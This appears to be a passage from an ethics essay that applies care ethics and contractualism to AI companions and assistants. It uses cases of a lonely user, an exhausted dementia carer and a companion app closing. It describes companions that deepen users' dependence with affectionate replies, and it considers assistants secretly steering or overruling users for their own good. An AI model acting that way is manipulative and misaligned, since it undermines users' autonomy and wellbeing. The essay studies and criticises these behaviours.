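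Daniel may be right about what suits him. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) mentions research on "satisfied dependents", who report both less loneliness and more problematic use. But given the dependency pattern in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the fact that he returns every night is poor evidence that the companion is good for him. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, uses conversations in which someone withdraws from people and comes to depend almost entirely on the chatbot. A chatbot that encourages this is failing its user, whether or not companions help people on average, and both views can accept that.

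### A daughter who asks for help with her father

Clare looks after her father, Leonard, who has advanced dementia and gets up five times a night. She hasn't slept properly for a month. At two in the morning she asks an AI assistant how to fit a lock to the outside of his bedroom door. All the assistant's information about Leonard comes from her.

A trustee for Leonard could object to a principle that let carers lock people in, because Leonard might be frightened for hours and unable to reach the toilet, and he could die in a fire. Clare has a strong objection to a principle that required her to get up five times every night for years. The test therefore favours an arrangement that spares both of them as much as possible, such as an alarm that wakes her only when he heads for the stairs, or a paid sitter on some nights. The assistant shouldn't help with the lock, but it also shouldn't just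 refuse, because that would leave Clare with the whole burden.

A care ethicist would probably reach the same answer by asking why Leonard gets up. He may be in pain, or looking for his wife. The ethicist would also ask how Clare is, since someone who wants a lock at that hour may mainly want to sleep. The studies of carers suggest that an assistant could fail to ask either question. It might list safety products, or sympathise with Clare and tell her that the lock sounds reasonable. This is an inference from how models answered other questions.

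Care ethics and contractualism differ over how far the assistant should believe Clare. If she writes that her father is perfectly happy with the door locked, the assistant can't check with anyone else, and she may believe it because she needs to. A care ethicist has reason to trust her, since she knows him best and their relationship is the source of most of his care. Scanlon's test calls for more caution, because the principle has to suit every assistant that hears only one side. People with dementia could reject a principle of accepting whatever a carer wrote, since some of them would suffer without anyone finding out, but carers could also reject a principle of treating every tired daughter with suspicion, because many of them would stop asking for help.

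A principle that Clare and Leonard could both accept would have the assistant ask a few questions useful to them both, such as whether Leonard could get out in a fire and whether he has seemed to be in pain. If the answers suggested serious danger, it would tell Clare plainly and help her reach somebody who could come to the house. It would still depend on her account, as a doctor on the telephone does.

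### A companion service that is about to close

Suppose a company decides to shut down a companion app that is losing money and has 5,000 users. Some users have talked to the same companion for three years, and one, a housebound woman called Vera, has no other daily conversation.

*Irresponsible Counselors* describes a study of Replika users who reported intense feelings of loss when the company's decisions abruptly changed or ended the relationship. Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Neither result shows how long such grief lasts after a service closes.

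Vera can reasonably reject a principle that lets companies switch off companions without notice. A few months' notice would cost the owners some money, but a sudden end could leave her with nobody to talk to and no time to find anyone. She probably can't reject closure itself, because the owners could object to running the service at a loss for the rest of her life. Scanlon's test would therefore require notice, a chance to save old conversations, and help in finding company for people in Vera's position. It would also forbid the company to exploit their fear by selling them a few more weeks at a high price.

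Care ethicists could disagree about the closure. On Collins's account, relationships that have value to the people in them deserve protection, so perhaps the company should try to find someone to keep the service going. But Held's mothering relation involves concern on both sides, and nothing shows that the companion will miss Vera. A care ethicist who stressed this would worry more about finding Vera some human company than about preserving her tie to the companion.

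Both care ethicists would want someone to find out how Vera was managing after the closure. Scanlon's test can require a follow-up call, but not further help that would burden someone more than going without it would burden her. On a care view, the responsibility may last as long as she needs help. If the company no longer has any staff, a public service or a charity would have to take over, and someone would have to arrange this before the closing date.

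There is some reason to doubt that it would be kind for the company to make the companions colder in the last few weeks so that people became less attached. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let people say goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. The people in the coldest group had talked to a cold model all month, so this doesn't show what happens when a warm one turns cold. More directly, Pasandi and Pasandi cite a Harvard Business School study as causal evidence that Replika's sudden changes of personality harmed users' mental health.

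### What would repair an assistant's failures

An assistant that helped Clare with the lock might do so because it never took Leonard's objection into account. He isn't its user, and he can't complain. Giving the assistant more information about him wouldn't help if it still ignored his interests. A trustee would fix this, such as a separate part of the system that made the case for Leonard before the assistant replied.

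An assistant can also count Leonard's objection without noticing what he needs. Suppose he gets up because he has a bladder infection. His trustee would object to leaving him in pain but doesn't know that he is, so the system lacks information. The results for CareGPT suggest that looking up what other carers have written may not be enough. The assistant probably needs facts about Leonard himself, and would have to ask Clare or his nurse for them.

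Such an AI would also have to keep asking carers what they need, because their needs can change. *A Taxonomy of Mental Health and Technology Needs* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 dementia carers whose difficulties changed between the early, middle and late stages of caring. Ordinary safety checks may not catch an assistant that stops paying attention, because, as *RubRIX* notes, a reply can dismiss a carer's distress without containing anything abusive or forbidden. Having models revise their answers against its list reduced such risks but didn't remove them.

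An assistant might know what Leonard needs and treat Clare only as a means of providing it. It would remind her about his pills at seven, suggest a walk at ten, and tell her to rest so that she could cope tomorrow. A trustee who represented only Leonard's interests would have no reason to object. Better information might make things worse for Clare, because a system that knew how much work she could do before she collapsed could ask for exactly that much. She might benefit from a trustee too, since she may never object on her own behalf. But the assistant mainly needs a different aim, one that includes her sleep, income and friendships for her own sake and not just because they help Leonard.

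*CareMirror* (2026) describes a design for dementia carers that comes closer to this aim by asking about their own well-being and directing them to support groups, respite services or professionals. This could make it easier for Clare to find a night sitter, but no change to the software would pay for one. If her town offers no respite, she will still be exhausted, and if she gives up her job, she will still be in the secondary dependency Kittay described.

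### Whether a caring AI would take over or keep people dependent

A system that aimed at Clare's or Daniel's good might start overruling them. Rousse wants AI design to move "from catering to caring", and cites the writer Brian Christian's point that carers often act against what someone wants at the moment for their overall good. Parents do this when they put a toddler to bed. But Daniel is an adult, and disability activists have long objected to helpers who take charge of adults' lives. A company that decided what was good for lonely men could also apply its opinion to a million of them at once.

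Care could also strengthen the dependence it responds to. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a conversation in which an AI companion called Alaric told a user "You mean so much to me" and said that it hurt to see the user remain stuck. The study suggests that such replies may reinforce the user's reliance on the relationship. Another participant felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". These examples don't show how often comforting replies deepen dependence.

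A developer who tries to avoid one of these dangers can easily cause the other. If the companion cuts Daniel's evenings short, it overrules him, but if it comforts him for as long as he likes, it may help keep him at home. Rousse reports the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that a good carer supports the other person's growing ability to run his own life rather than aiming at a fixed result. That is a good description of care, but a company could still impose a fixed result by deciding that Daniel isn't really running his own life until he has made three friends.

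Users could reasonably reject a principle that let an assistant secretly steer them for their own good, because they could never tell whether it was answering their question or managing them. They would have a much weaker objection to an assistant that told them what it had noticed and let them turn such comments off. Baier's test supports the same rule, since secret steering works only while the user doesn't know about it. The rule needs an exception for emergencies, and it doesn't protect a small child or Leonard, who can't use the setting and would need someone to decide for them.

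Daniel might turn the comments off in his first week and forget about them. The companion could ask him every few months whether he still wanted them off. An isolated man would have little reason to object to that, though he would have good reason to object if it asked every evening. Neither theory determines how often is too often, so the developer would have to find out from people like Daniel.
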